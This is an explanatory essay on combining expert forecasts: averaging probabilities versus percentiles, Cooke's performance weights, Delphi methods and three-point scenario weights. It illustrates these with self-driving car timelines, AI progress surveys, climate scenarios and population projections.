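Statisticians call this kind of interview formal elicitation. It starts with an event that someone could later check. "The first year in which Level 4 cars make up at least 1% of new registrations in the EU and the UK" would work, provided every expert uses the same definition of Level 4.

Each expert then gives a P10, a P50 and a P90 for the year of arrival. Many analysts ask for P5 and P95 instead, and some want more detail. In *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of a childbirth injury, the experts gave a median and two ranges, one with a 50% chance of containing the true value and one with a 90% chance. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that asking for the outer values first keeps people from anchoring on their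 best guess. The European researchers did nearly the opposite when they showed their experts a draft with the dates already filled in.

An expert who forecasts an arrival date also needs to estimate the chance that the event never happens. Suppose an expert puts that chance at 20% and gives 2040 as the median year if Level 4 does reach 1%. The chance of arrival by 2040 is then half of 80%, or 40%, so 2040 is the expert's P40 and the median is later. The expert has no P90, because the chance of arrival never rises above 80%.

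An analyst can include "never" in an average by treating it as a probability. If one expert gives a 20% chance that Level 4 will never arrive and another gives 0%, the average is 10%. Five of the seven experts in the European study expected Level 5 cars to be unavailable in 2050, and those answers couldn't be included in an average of dates. If the researchers had asked each expert for the probability of arrival by 2050, they could have averaged the answers.

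### Two experts, two kinds of average

Suppose expert A's distribution for the arrival year is a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on 2030, and expert B's is centred on 2045. Each has a standard deviation of 3 years, so each expert sees about a two-in-three chance that the date will fall within 3 years of the centre.

The analyst could average their percentiles by taking the midpoints of the two P10s, the two P50s and the two P90s. Or the analyst could average their probabilities that the technology has arrived by each year, which gives a new distribution. For 2033, for example, A's probability is 84% and B's is close to zero, so the average is 42%.

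| | P10 | P50 | P90 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2026.2 | 2030 | 2033.8 | 3 |
| Expert B | 2041.2 | 2045 | 2048.8 | 3 |
| Average of percentiles | 2033.7 | 2037.5 | 2041.3 | 3 |
| Average of probabilities | 2027.5 | 2037.5 | 2047.5 | 8.1 |

The P10 in the last row is the date when the average reaches 10%. B contributes nothing that early, so this happens when A reaches 20%, which is 0.84 standard deviations before 2030. The P90 can be found the same way from B.

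Averaging the two experts' percentiles gives a single bell curve with an 80% chance of arrival between about 2034 and 2041, but A and B each give only an 11% chance of arrival in that period.

The average of the probabilities keeps both opinions, so it has two peaks, at 2030 and 2045. Its median is still 2037.5, though only 5% of its probability lies between 2035 and 2040. A sees a 0.6% chance that the technology arrives later than 2037.5, and B sees a 0.6% chance that it arrives earlier. A baseline scenario of 2037 would therefore use a date that neither expert expects.

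If B had said 2095 instead of 2045, the average of percentiles would be just as narrow but centred on 2062.5. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give a more extreme example, in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, which overlaps neither range.

### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

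The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

For A and B this is

(9 + 9)/2 + (2045 − 2030)²/4 = 9 + 56.25 = 65.25

Of the total variance, 9 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 56.25, or 86%, comes from disagreement between them. Averaging their percentiles keeps only the 9. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proved that the variance left by this method is never more than the average of the experts' own variances, however far apart their estimates are.

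The split also shows where more work would reduce the variance most. If A and B each became certain of their own date, the variance would fall only from 65.25 to 56.25. If they settled their disagreement, it would fall to 9. So it is worth asking why they differ before averaging their estimates. If A was thinking of robotaxis and B of private cars, most of the variance comes from an ambiguous question.

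### Which average does better?

Whether to average probabilities or percentiles depends on why the forecasts disagree, according to a paper on forecasting epidemics, *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023). If each forecast is a possible account of how the world works, the analyst should average probabilities, which keeps the disagreement. If all the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same distribution, the disagreement is like sampling error, and averaging percentiles cancels it. The second case might apply to ten teams that fit similar models to the same data. It doesn't apply to A and B, because their dates are five standard deviations apart.

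Some researchers defend averaging percentiles. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler showed that averaging percentiles gives a narrower distribution than averaging probabilities, with the same mean, and argued that it can still be the better forecast. They tested both methods on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Busetti found that averaging percentiles did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. Averaging probabilities is also known to give too wide a distribution when every expert is well calibrated but they don't all agree.

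Experts are often not well calibrated, though. Cooke compared the methods on 49 panels, in which 530 experts had answered 580 questions with known answers. For each panel, he tested whether the true answers fell inside and outside each method's ranges about as often as they should. At the 5% level, the average of percentiles failed in 28 panels and the equally weighted average of probabilities failed in 2. Most panels had only 10 to 16 questions, so passing is weak evidence that a distribution is accurate, but 28 failures are strong evidence that averaging percentiles often produces poorly calibrated distributions.

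Only 26% of the individual experts passed the same test, but the average of their probabilities passed in 47 of the 49 panels. Howerton and colleagues' review suggests this happens because disagreement among experts widens the averaged distribution, which makes up for individual ranges that are too narrow. Averaging percentiles instead of probabilities loses this extra width.

The method matters even to someone who only wants a single best guess. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged probabilities was close to 200. Over 570 such questions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from averaging probabilities first. (Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% reduction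 in error, but a ratio of 1.46 is a reduction of about 32%.)

An analyst who worries that the average of probabilities is too wide can trim it. With five experts, this means dropping the highest and lowest probability for each year and averaging the other three. Trimming needs a reasonably large panel, because with only five experts it discards 40% of the evidence for each year. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, an evaluation of American COVID-19 projections, compares trimmed and untrimmed versions.

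### Cooke's performance weights

Equal weights are the simplest choice, and Howerton and colleagues call them surprisingly robust. The best-known alternative is Roger Cooke's "Classical Model", in which experts earn their weight by answering test questions. Analysts have used it on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the eruption on the island of Montserrat. It works like this:

1. Each expert gives P5, P50 and P95 for the target question and for ten or more test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will.
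2. The analyst scores each expert's statistical accuracy. The three percentiles mark out four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.
3. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with the spread of everyone's answers.
4. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight, and the analyst sets the cut-off where the combined distribution itself scores best on the test questions.
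5. The analyst averages the experts' probabilities using these weights.

For the accuracy score, let N be the number of test questions, s the share of true answers that landed in an interval, and p the share that should have. The analyst computes

T = 2N × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s/p)

and looks up the chance that a perfectly accurate expert would get a T at least this large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That chance is the score. Suppose an expert's ten true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the intervals. T is 1.5 and the score is 0.68. An overconfident expert, whose ten answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, gets a T of 15 and a score of 0.002. Even if the second expert were three times as informative, the weight would be less than 1% of the first expert's.

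Weights can change the median a great deal when experts fall into two camps. If A gets 80% of the weight and B 20%, the median moves from 2037.5 to 2031, while the P10 moves only from 2027.5 to 2026.5 and the P90 from 2047.5 to 2045.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weights naturally do well on the questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that they beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when scored on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised the more important question of whether they do well on others. Analysts can rarely check this on the target questions, because they consulted experts for answers nobody had. Instead, they set the weights on some test questions and score the result on the rest.

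Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, split the questions in each of 13 studies in half, set the weights on each half and scored them on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke estimated the probability of that happening by chance at about 1 in 800, but each study supplied two comparisons from the same panel, so they are not fully independent.

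Cooke also objected that leaving out one question is biased against the method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If the coin lands heads five times and tails five times, the two deserve equal weight. Removing one tail gives the expert who favoured heads four times the weight of the other, so the weighted forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of being tails. Whichever toss is removed, the forecast gives its actual result the same 32% chance.

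Colson and Cooke used 80% of the test questions to set each expert's weight, scored the weights on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. These performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues added newer studies. The gain was largest in studies where one expert did well enough to receive all the weight.

These tests rank methods by Cooke's own measure, accuracy times informativeness. On accuracy alone, equal weights did better on the new questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights won overall because their ranges were much narrower. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of food-borne disease, found the same trade-off. Someone who mainly fears being surprised may therefore prefer equal weights. Cooke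 is also an author of most of the favourable tests, though the data are public and others have used them. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) scored several methods by the probability each had given to the true answer. The paper's own Bayesian method beat Cooke's in most cases, but it beat equal weights even more often.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes Bolger and Rowe's objection to the weights themselves. They argued that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgments. If they were right, differences between experts in these studies would be mostly luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel. The real panels differed from the shuffled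 ones far more than chance would explain. Some experts are therefore better than others at this task, but ten questions may not always identify them.

The newest objection, from Calleo (2026) in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, is that the scoring treats the test questions as independent, when they often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. One shared surprise can then make a well-calibrated expert miss many questions at once. In simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo proposes correcting the score and keeping the weights.

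In automated driving, test questions about last year's robotaxi rides in ten cities would share one cause, the pace of a few companies, so an expert who underrated those companies would get all ten wrong. A better set would also cover insurance claims, sensor prices and how long regulators take to approve a vehicle. Even then, the tests show only that skill on some test questions carries over to others, not that someone who knows the present state of an industry can predict when an event fifteen years away will happen. For a panel of seven, weighting the experts equally is probably safer.

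### Letting the experts talk

In a Delphi survey, such as Underwood's in 2014, a facilitator shows the experts the group's answers without names, and the experts then revise their own. The method was originally meant to produce consensus. Hanea and colleagues report that answers may converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate, and that improving accuracy seems to require sharing reasons as well as estimates.

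Suppose A moves to 2034 and B to 2041 after seeing each other's answers. The variance of their averaged probabilities falls from 65.25 to 21.25. The narrower distribution is an improvement if they moved because they discovered that they had defined Level 4 differently. If they moved because neither wanted to be the outlier, the analyst has no new information to justify the drop in uncertainty.

Hanea and colleagues use a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts answer alone, then see the group's answers and discuss them openly, which clears up misunderstandings. They then give a second estimate anonymously, so nobody has to defend a position or defer to a senior colleague. The analyst averages the second estimates without requiring the experts to agree. For arrival dates, this method seems better than a traditional Delphi survey because much of the disagreement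 is about definitions.

### From a distribution to three cases

People who need to run a model or make a decision usually can't use a whole distribution, so they replace it with a few cases. If the cases are P10, P50 and P90, the usual weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. P10 gets 0.3 rather than 0.1 because it represents the whole early part of the distribution, not just the years before P10.

The weights are chosen to reproduce the mean and variance of the original distribution. Expert A's P10 and P90 are 3.84 years either side of 2030, so with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 the variance of the three cases is 2 × 0.3 × 3.84², or about 8.9, close to the true 9. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would give 3.0, a third of the true variance.

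Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, trace the 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 rule to a 1972 memo at the oil company Exxon. They tested it against other rules on about 2,800 shapes of distribution. These are the average errors for the bell-shaped ones with limits at both ends:

| Rule | Percentiles | Weights | Error in mean | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
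| Extended Pearson-Tukey | P5, P50, P95 | 0.185, 0.63, 0.185 | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| Extended Swanson-Megill | P10, P50, P90 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| McNamee-Celona | P10, P50, P90 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.3% | 20.4% |

Hammond and Bickel generally recommend the extended Pearson-Tukey rule. It requires P5 and P95, so the analyst has to choose it before the interviews. The other two rules become less accurate as distributions become more lopsided, and distributions of arrival dates are often lopsided.

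The analyst should apply the weights to whatever the decision depends on, not only to the dates. In the tractor example, P10 was 2029, P50 was 2033 and P90 was 2045. Suppose a training college wants to know how many years before 2050 driverless tractors will have had at least 1% of sales. The three cases give 21, 17 and 5 years, and the weighted average is 14.6, compared with 17 for the baseline alone. If an expert gives "never" a separate probability of 20%, it becomes a fourth case, and the other three split the remaining 80% into weights of 0.24, 0.32 and 0.24.

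None of the rules suits a distribution with a peak at each end. Hammond and Bickel warn against using them on U-shaped distributions, and the average of A's and B's probabilities is nearly U-shaped. The 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 rule would put 40% of the weight on 2037.5, a date both experts think very unlikely. Taking three cases from each expert and halving their weights works better. The six cases have a variance of 65.1, almost exactly that of the averaged distribution. If six cases are too many, two cases, 2030 and 2045 at 50% each, describe the disagreement better than three.

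### Why dates from a literature can't carry weights

The same weights work only for published scenarios whose dates are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of someone's probability distribution. In the European study, Duboz and colleagues chose 2030, 2035 and 2040 to cover a spread of estimates, so multiplying the study's value-added totals by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gives a meaningless figure of about €1.67 trillion.

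Suppose the true distribution for Level 4 is normal with a median of 2035. If 2030 and 2040 are its P10 and P90, its standard deviation is 3.9 years, and the weighted cases closely match that. If they are its P25 and P75, the standard deviation is 7.4 years, but the weighted cases still give 3.9. Changing the weights on these three dates can't fix this, because even putting half the weight on each end gives a standard deviation of only 5 years. The analyst needs to know which percentiles the dates are, and the literature doesn't contain that information.

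Published dates also leave out one of the two parts of the variance, each expert's own doubt, because most are single years. The spread among them reflects only disagreement between experts. In 2020, RAND forecast Level 4 taxis for 2024 and MIT forecast them for 2025. A range from one date to the other would be a year wide, though neither team can have been that sure. In other cases the spread is too wide because the sources give dates for different events.

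An analyst who has only the existing literature can still give probabilities, but they have to be the analyst's own. The analyst would state, with reasons, the chance that Level 4 cars will have reached 1% of new cars by 2030, by 2035 and by 2040. Some planners would object to giving probabilities at all. Interviews are a better source. If the European researchers had covered fewer topics in their interviews, they could have asked each expert for percentiles and a chance of "never", at least for Level 4, and averaged the answers in a spreadsheet.

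## What uncertainty do three scenarios leave out, and would probabilities restore it?

An analyst chooses the slow and fast scenarios, and the real uncertainty can be much larger than the gap between them. In the European study, that gap for Level 4 cars is ten years, from 2030 to 2040. It doesn't show how likely a date outside those years is, or whether all three scenarios could be wrong in the same direction. Probabilities solve part of this problem. Climate scientists have argued since 2001 over whether experts should supply them, and some AI forecasters now attach them to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

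### What the gap leaves out

Duboz and colleagues give their scenarios no weights, so the chance of a date outside the range could be 20% or 50%, depending on whether 2030 and 2040 are P10 and P90 or P25 and P75. Weights would not be enough by themselves, because each scenario stands for many futures. Incompatible national laws might hold Level 4 cars back until 2040, but they might also hold them back until 2036 or 2047. Suppose the three dates have weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the true date could vary around each of them with a standard deviation of 4 years. Then

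variance = spread between the scenarios + spread within them = 15 + 16 = 31

which is a standard deviation of 5.6 years. The three dates alone give 3.9.

The spread within a scenario can easily exceed the gap between scenarios. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI professionals and others how fast the American economy would grow if AI progress by 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–2029 overall and 3.3% if progress was rapid, a difference of 0.8 points. But within the rapid scenario, the median 10th and 90th percentiles were 1.2% and 5.5%, a range of 4.3 points. The experts' disagreement about the long run also came mostly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive, so scenarios that varied only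 the speed of progress would leave out the larger source of disagreement.

A single scale from slow to fast also links features that can vary separately. Duboz and colleagues pair a late start with slow uptake, so their range has no place for BITRE's scenario of cars that arrive late and then spread fast. The pairing makes it hard to judge how likely the slow scenario is. If the start date, the speed of uptake and the ceiling each have a 30% chance of matching the slow scenario, the chance that all three match it is 2.7% if they are independent, and could be as high as 30% if the same causes drive them. The European stories imply some connection, since poor legislation and low trust go together in them, but they don't show how strong it is.

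Most three-speed studies leave little or no room for the possibility that a technology never spreads. In all three European scenarios, Level 4 cars reach 1% of sales by 2040 and then spread. Even researchers who ask about that possibility can leave it out when they report their results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI specialists, economists and others. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning a system that does nearly all non-physical work better than most professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. In its heading, the institute left out that condition and wrote that most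 experts expect it before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050".

The 2050 date holds only for the 80% of cases in which the event happens. The conditional quartiles were 2039 and 2065, so the overall chances work out roughly as follows:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading. This is approximate, because the median probability and the median dates may come from different experts.

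Assumptions that all three scenarios share are harder to notice, because changing them leaves the relative gap between scenarios intact. Duboz and colleagues use the same equipment costs in every scenario. If those costs turn out to be half as high, value added halves in every scenario. The ratio of fast to slow stays the same, but the baseline falls to €750 billion, below the original slow figure of €950 billion. The study's range therefore doesn't cover even a moderate error in equipment costs, which had to be estimated decades ahead.

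Some reports at least state some of the assumptions their scenarios share. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists among its key findings that AI capabilities will continue to increase, so readers who expect a plateau can see that they disagree with it.

### When the sources agree

A range built from published dates leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves of LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who give quartiles as well as a best guess. Across all the questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the variation and their own uncertainty for the other 49%, which a collection of best guesses would leave out.

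Experts forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips Level 4 or 5 vehicles would provide in 2030. The estimated share at the time of the forecast was 0.27%. The experts' best guesses had a median of 20%, and the middle half of them ran from 10% to 40%. When the researchers averaged the experts' full probability distributions, the middle half of the combined distribution ran from about 7% to 46%. This range is only modestly wider because the experts' best guesses already differed so much. On a question where experts agreed, their best guesses would have almost no spread, however unsure each expert was.

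Sources can also agree and be wrong. FrontierMath is a test of problems that take mathematicians hours or days to solve. In 2025, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI score to be 75% by the end of 2030, and fewer than a quarter of the experts had a best guess of 90% or more. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the score at 94% by September 2026. If an analyst had built three scenarios from the middle of those best guesses, the score would have passed the fast case more than four years before the end of 2030.

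Probabilities make this kind of error easier to find, but they don't remove it. If every expert relies on the same trend, the average of their distributions does too. But an expert who gave 90% by 2026 a 1% chance learns something if that happens, while an author who called it "outside the fast scenario" can reply that scenarios are not predictions.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Researchers used six computer models to produce the report's 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The IPCC did not assign probabilities to the scenarios and said that there was "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario".

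The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), where he wanted an assessment of how likely dangerous warming was. His argument assumes that a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a harm needs to know both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The IPCC's assessment (2007) attributes a second premise to Schneider and others, that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do so without knowing the established techniques for controlling bias.

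Events soon supported the second premise. By July 2001 climate modellers who needed a probability distribution for future warming were treating 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting makes the probability of each kind of future depend on how many scenarios of that kind somebody happened to write, so it is less neutral than it looks. If a set contains one slow scenario, one middle one and three fast ones, equal weights give fast growth a 60% chance. Deleting two of the fast ones would cut that to 33%, although nothing in the world had changed.

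Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on the emissions report, replied in *Nature* that July with *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001). They advised studying all the potential outcomes rather than guessing which is most likely, and argued that social systems differ from natural ones. A physicist can repeat an experiment and count how often each result occurs, but nobody can rerun the 21st century. Its emissions also depend on what people choose, including what they choose after reading the forecast.

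Many statisticians treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that happens only once. Researchers can check such beliefs against the outcomes of many events, as Cooke did with expert panels. But those panels answered questions whose answers could be checked, so they are weak evidence that anyone can judge the chances of an emissions path eighty years long.

The point about choice needs a different reply, which is to make the probability conditional. The emissions scenarios already assumed no new climate policies, so they left out the choice that their main readers, governments, had to make. Experts could have estimated the chances of high or low emissions on that assumption. A government doesn't control other people's choices, just as it doesn't control the weather, and forecasters routinely give probabilities for elections, which also depend on people's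 choices.

Conditioning works less well when whoever writes the scenarios also makes some of the choices. Law is a main difference between the slow and fast scenarios for European cars, and the European Commission, whose researchers wrote the study, proposes much of that law. A probability for "incompatible national laws" would partly be a forecast of the Commission's own success, and publishing a low chance of success might discourage investment that depends on it. The researchers could still give the chance that Level 4 reaches 1% by 2035 if the member states harmonise their rules, and the chance if they don't. Comparing the two would also show readers how much the laws matter, which they can't learn from the scenarios alone.

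A third objection, which the 2007 assessment attributes partly to Robert Lempert and colleagues, concerns "deep uncertainty". When experts dispute the model itself as well as its inputs, a probability may misrepresent how little anybody knows. The 2000 report made a similar point about things left out because its authors didn't know about them, and called such omissions "non-quantifiable and irreducible". The objection is right about precision, since a figure of 37% for Level 4 by 2035 would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

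It doesn't follow that probabilities are useless, because a decision may need only a rough one. Suppose a city is considering a car park that will make €6 million if private cars stay popular until 2040 and lose €14 million if cheap robotaxis empty it. Building pays if the chance of the first outcome is above

14 / (14 + 6) = 70%

If the experts' estimates range from 75% to 95%, the city can build without settling who is right. If they range from 40% to 90%, it should look for a cheaper or reversible plan, such as a car park it can convert to other uses. Lempert's similar alternative is to look for plans that do reasonably well across many futures. But somebody must still decide which futures to leave out, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

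Granger Morgan and David Keith (2008) raised another problem in a paper on projecting energy use and emissions. The more detail a story contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to think of other routes to the same outcome. But added detail makes a story less probable. Suppose a slow scenario has Level 4 cars arriving late because of little investment, incompatible laws and public distrust. If each has a 40% chance, the chance of all three is at most 40%, and it is 6.4% if they are independent. The cars could also be late because insurers refuse to cover them or because the equipment stays expensive.

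An analyst should attach probabilities to ranges of dates rather than to whole scenarios. The European slow scenario, with its story and its date of 2040, has almost no chance of happening in every detail. It is more useful to estimate how likely Level 4 is to reach 1% after, say, 2037, for any reason. Once each range has a probability, the analyst can use the story as an example of how the late range might come about.

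### How demographers got their probabilities

Population forecasters published low, medium and high variants for decades before the UN began to give probabilities. That change illustrates what probabilities can fix in three-scenario forecasts and what they require.

The UN's high and low variants assume that women in every country will have half a child more, or half a child fewer, than in the medium variant. In the 2019 projections this gave 15.6 billion and 7.3 billion people in 2100, a gap of 8.3 billion. The 95% interval in the same projections, 9.4 to 12.7 billion, is only 3.3 billion wide. The variants are further apart because they assume that fertility will be above the medium variant in every country, or below it in every country, for the whole century. Fertility will actually be higher than expected in some countries and lower in others, so the errors will partly cancel.

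Suppose four regions each have a population forecast with a 95% margin of error of 100 million either way. If all four errors go in the same direction, the total could be wrong by 400 million. If they are independent, the total's 95% margin of error is the square root of 4 × 100², or 200 million. For a single country, varying fertility by a fixed half a child can instead understate the uncertainty. Half a child is a big change where women have 1.5 children on average, but a small one where they have five and the pace of decline is uncertain.

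So the gap between the low and high scenarios was not a measure of uncertainty, and treating it as one overstated the uncertainty about the world total. An analyst forecasting the adoption of automated cars could make the same mistake by setting every input to its worst value at once and calling the result the slow case.

The UN's statisticians could estimate probabilities because they had something close to repeated trials. They took the record of changes in each country's fertility and life expectancy since 1950 and simulated thousands of possible futures with similar variation. This partly answers Grübler and Nakićenović, since having children is as much a human choice as burning coal. But the method depends on about 200 national histories, and there are far fewer useful precedents for total emissions. There are none for self-driving cars, so a forecast has to draw on other products. The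 published imitation coefficients for vehicles would put peak sales anywhere from under 5 to 41 years after launch, so a distribution based on them would reflect the uncertainty but be extremely wide.

Even with good data, a probability is reliable only if the model behind it is right. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation projected a world population of 8.8 billion in 2100, below the UN's 95% interval, because it expected fertility to fall further as more women got education and contraception. The UN's interval accounted for past variation but not for the possibility that a different model of fertility might be better.

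### Slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

AI forecasters have tried the combination that the climate panel refused, scenarios with a weight on each. In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP gave its members three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

| Scenario | Software | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | No Level 5 cars |
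| Moderate | AI does almost all the freelance jobs that take up to 5 days | Level 5 robotaxis exist |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Level 5 robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

The descriptions also cover novels, scientific research, household robots and running a business. They specify what AI can do cheaply and reliably, not how many people use it, so Level 5 robotaxis could exist in the moderate scenario even if almost nobody rode in them.

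Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out. *Introducing LEAP*, its post announcing the results, now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

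A predicted vote share can differ a great deal from a probability, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed. Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average vote share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute penalises the square of the error, as titotal reports, she should answer 36%. If it penalised the absolute error, she should answer 20%, the more likely result. The vote share equals her probability only if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

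Few people work through this in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster (a person with a record of very accurate forecasts) admitted answering the simpler question about the chance of rapid progress. The 23% is therefore a mixture of answers to different questions, in unknown proportions. The institute defends its question by saying that it can score a predicted vote in 2030, whereas "was progress rapid?" has no agreed answer, and that it trusts the panel's judgement more than any one member's. Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but they don't justify asking only about the vote, and titotal suggests asking experts for their own probabilities as well.

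Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026 and did collect probabilities, for which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. These are the average answers, beside LEAP's:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 (predicted vote shares) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
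| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The economists' figure for rapid progress may be lower because they are a different group or because they were asked a different question. The averages also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Among the AI professionals surveyed, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

### What the weights make possible

If scenarios have weights, a reader can combine the forecasts made for each one into a single figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress by 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If the figure for moderate progress is halfway between these, at 6%, the overall risk is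 5.8% using LEAP's predicted vote shares as weights and 5.0% using the economists' probabilities. The dispute over what the 23% means therefore matters little for this calculation.

In the same survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. Experts also saw a one-in-four chance that reported losses in the rapid scenario would reach $93 billion or more. A chart that stopped at $70 billion would therefore leave out about half of the range between $46 billion and $93 billion.

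The next wave, in June and July 2026, did the same for possible benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected American growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–2049 after rapid progress. The two groups' forecasts differed by 1.5 percentage points a year even though both assumed the same fast scenario.

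Forecasters can also revise probabilities as evidence arrives. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Unweighted scenarios can't show a gradual shift like that, because forecasters can only keep or drop each one.

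### What the weights still miss

LEAP's members had to divide 100% among three scenarios, so any future slower than "slow" counted as slow, and any faster than "rapid" as rapid. The survey team didn't design the question to cover extreme outcomes. A commenter on titotal's post complained that the slow scenario was very ambitious, mainly because it includes robots that load a dishwasher, and put the chance of reaching all of it by 2030 below one in a thousand. Panelists who agreed would still have had to put their probability on "slow", so the 28% may include answers from people who expected far less.

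The complaint now looks weak for software. In April 2026 the best AI model could complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert about 1.5 hours, according to the research organisation METR. On 8 May METR added a newer model that managed just over 3 hours. The median LEAP expert, answering around the same time, expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The complaint may still be fair for robots, which shows the problem with putting robots and software in the same scenario. A world with superhuman AI programmers and clumsy robots would match the "rapid" scenario on software and the "slow" one on robots. Each panelist has to decide which matters more, so two people who expect the same future can give different answers.

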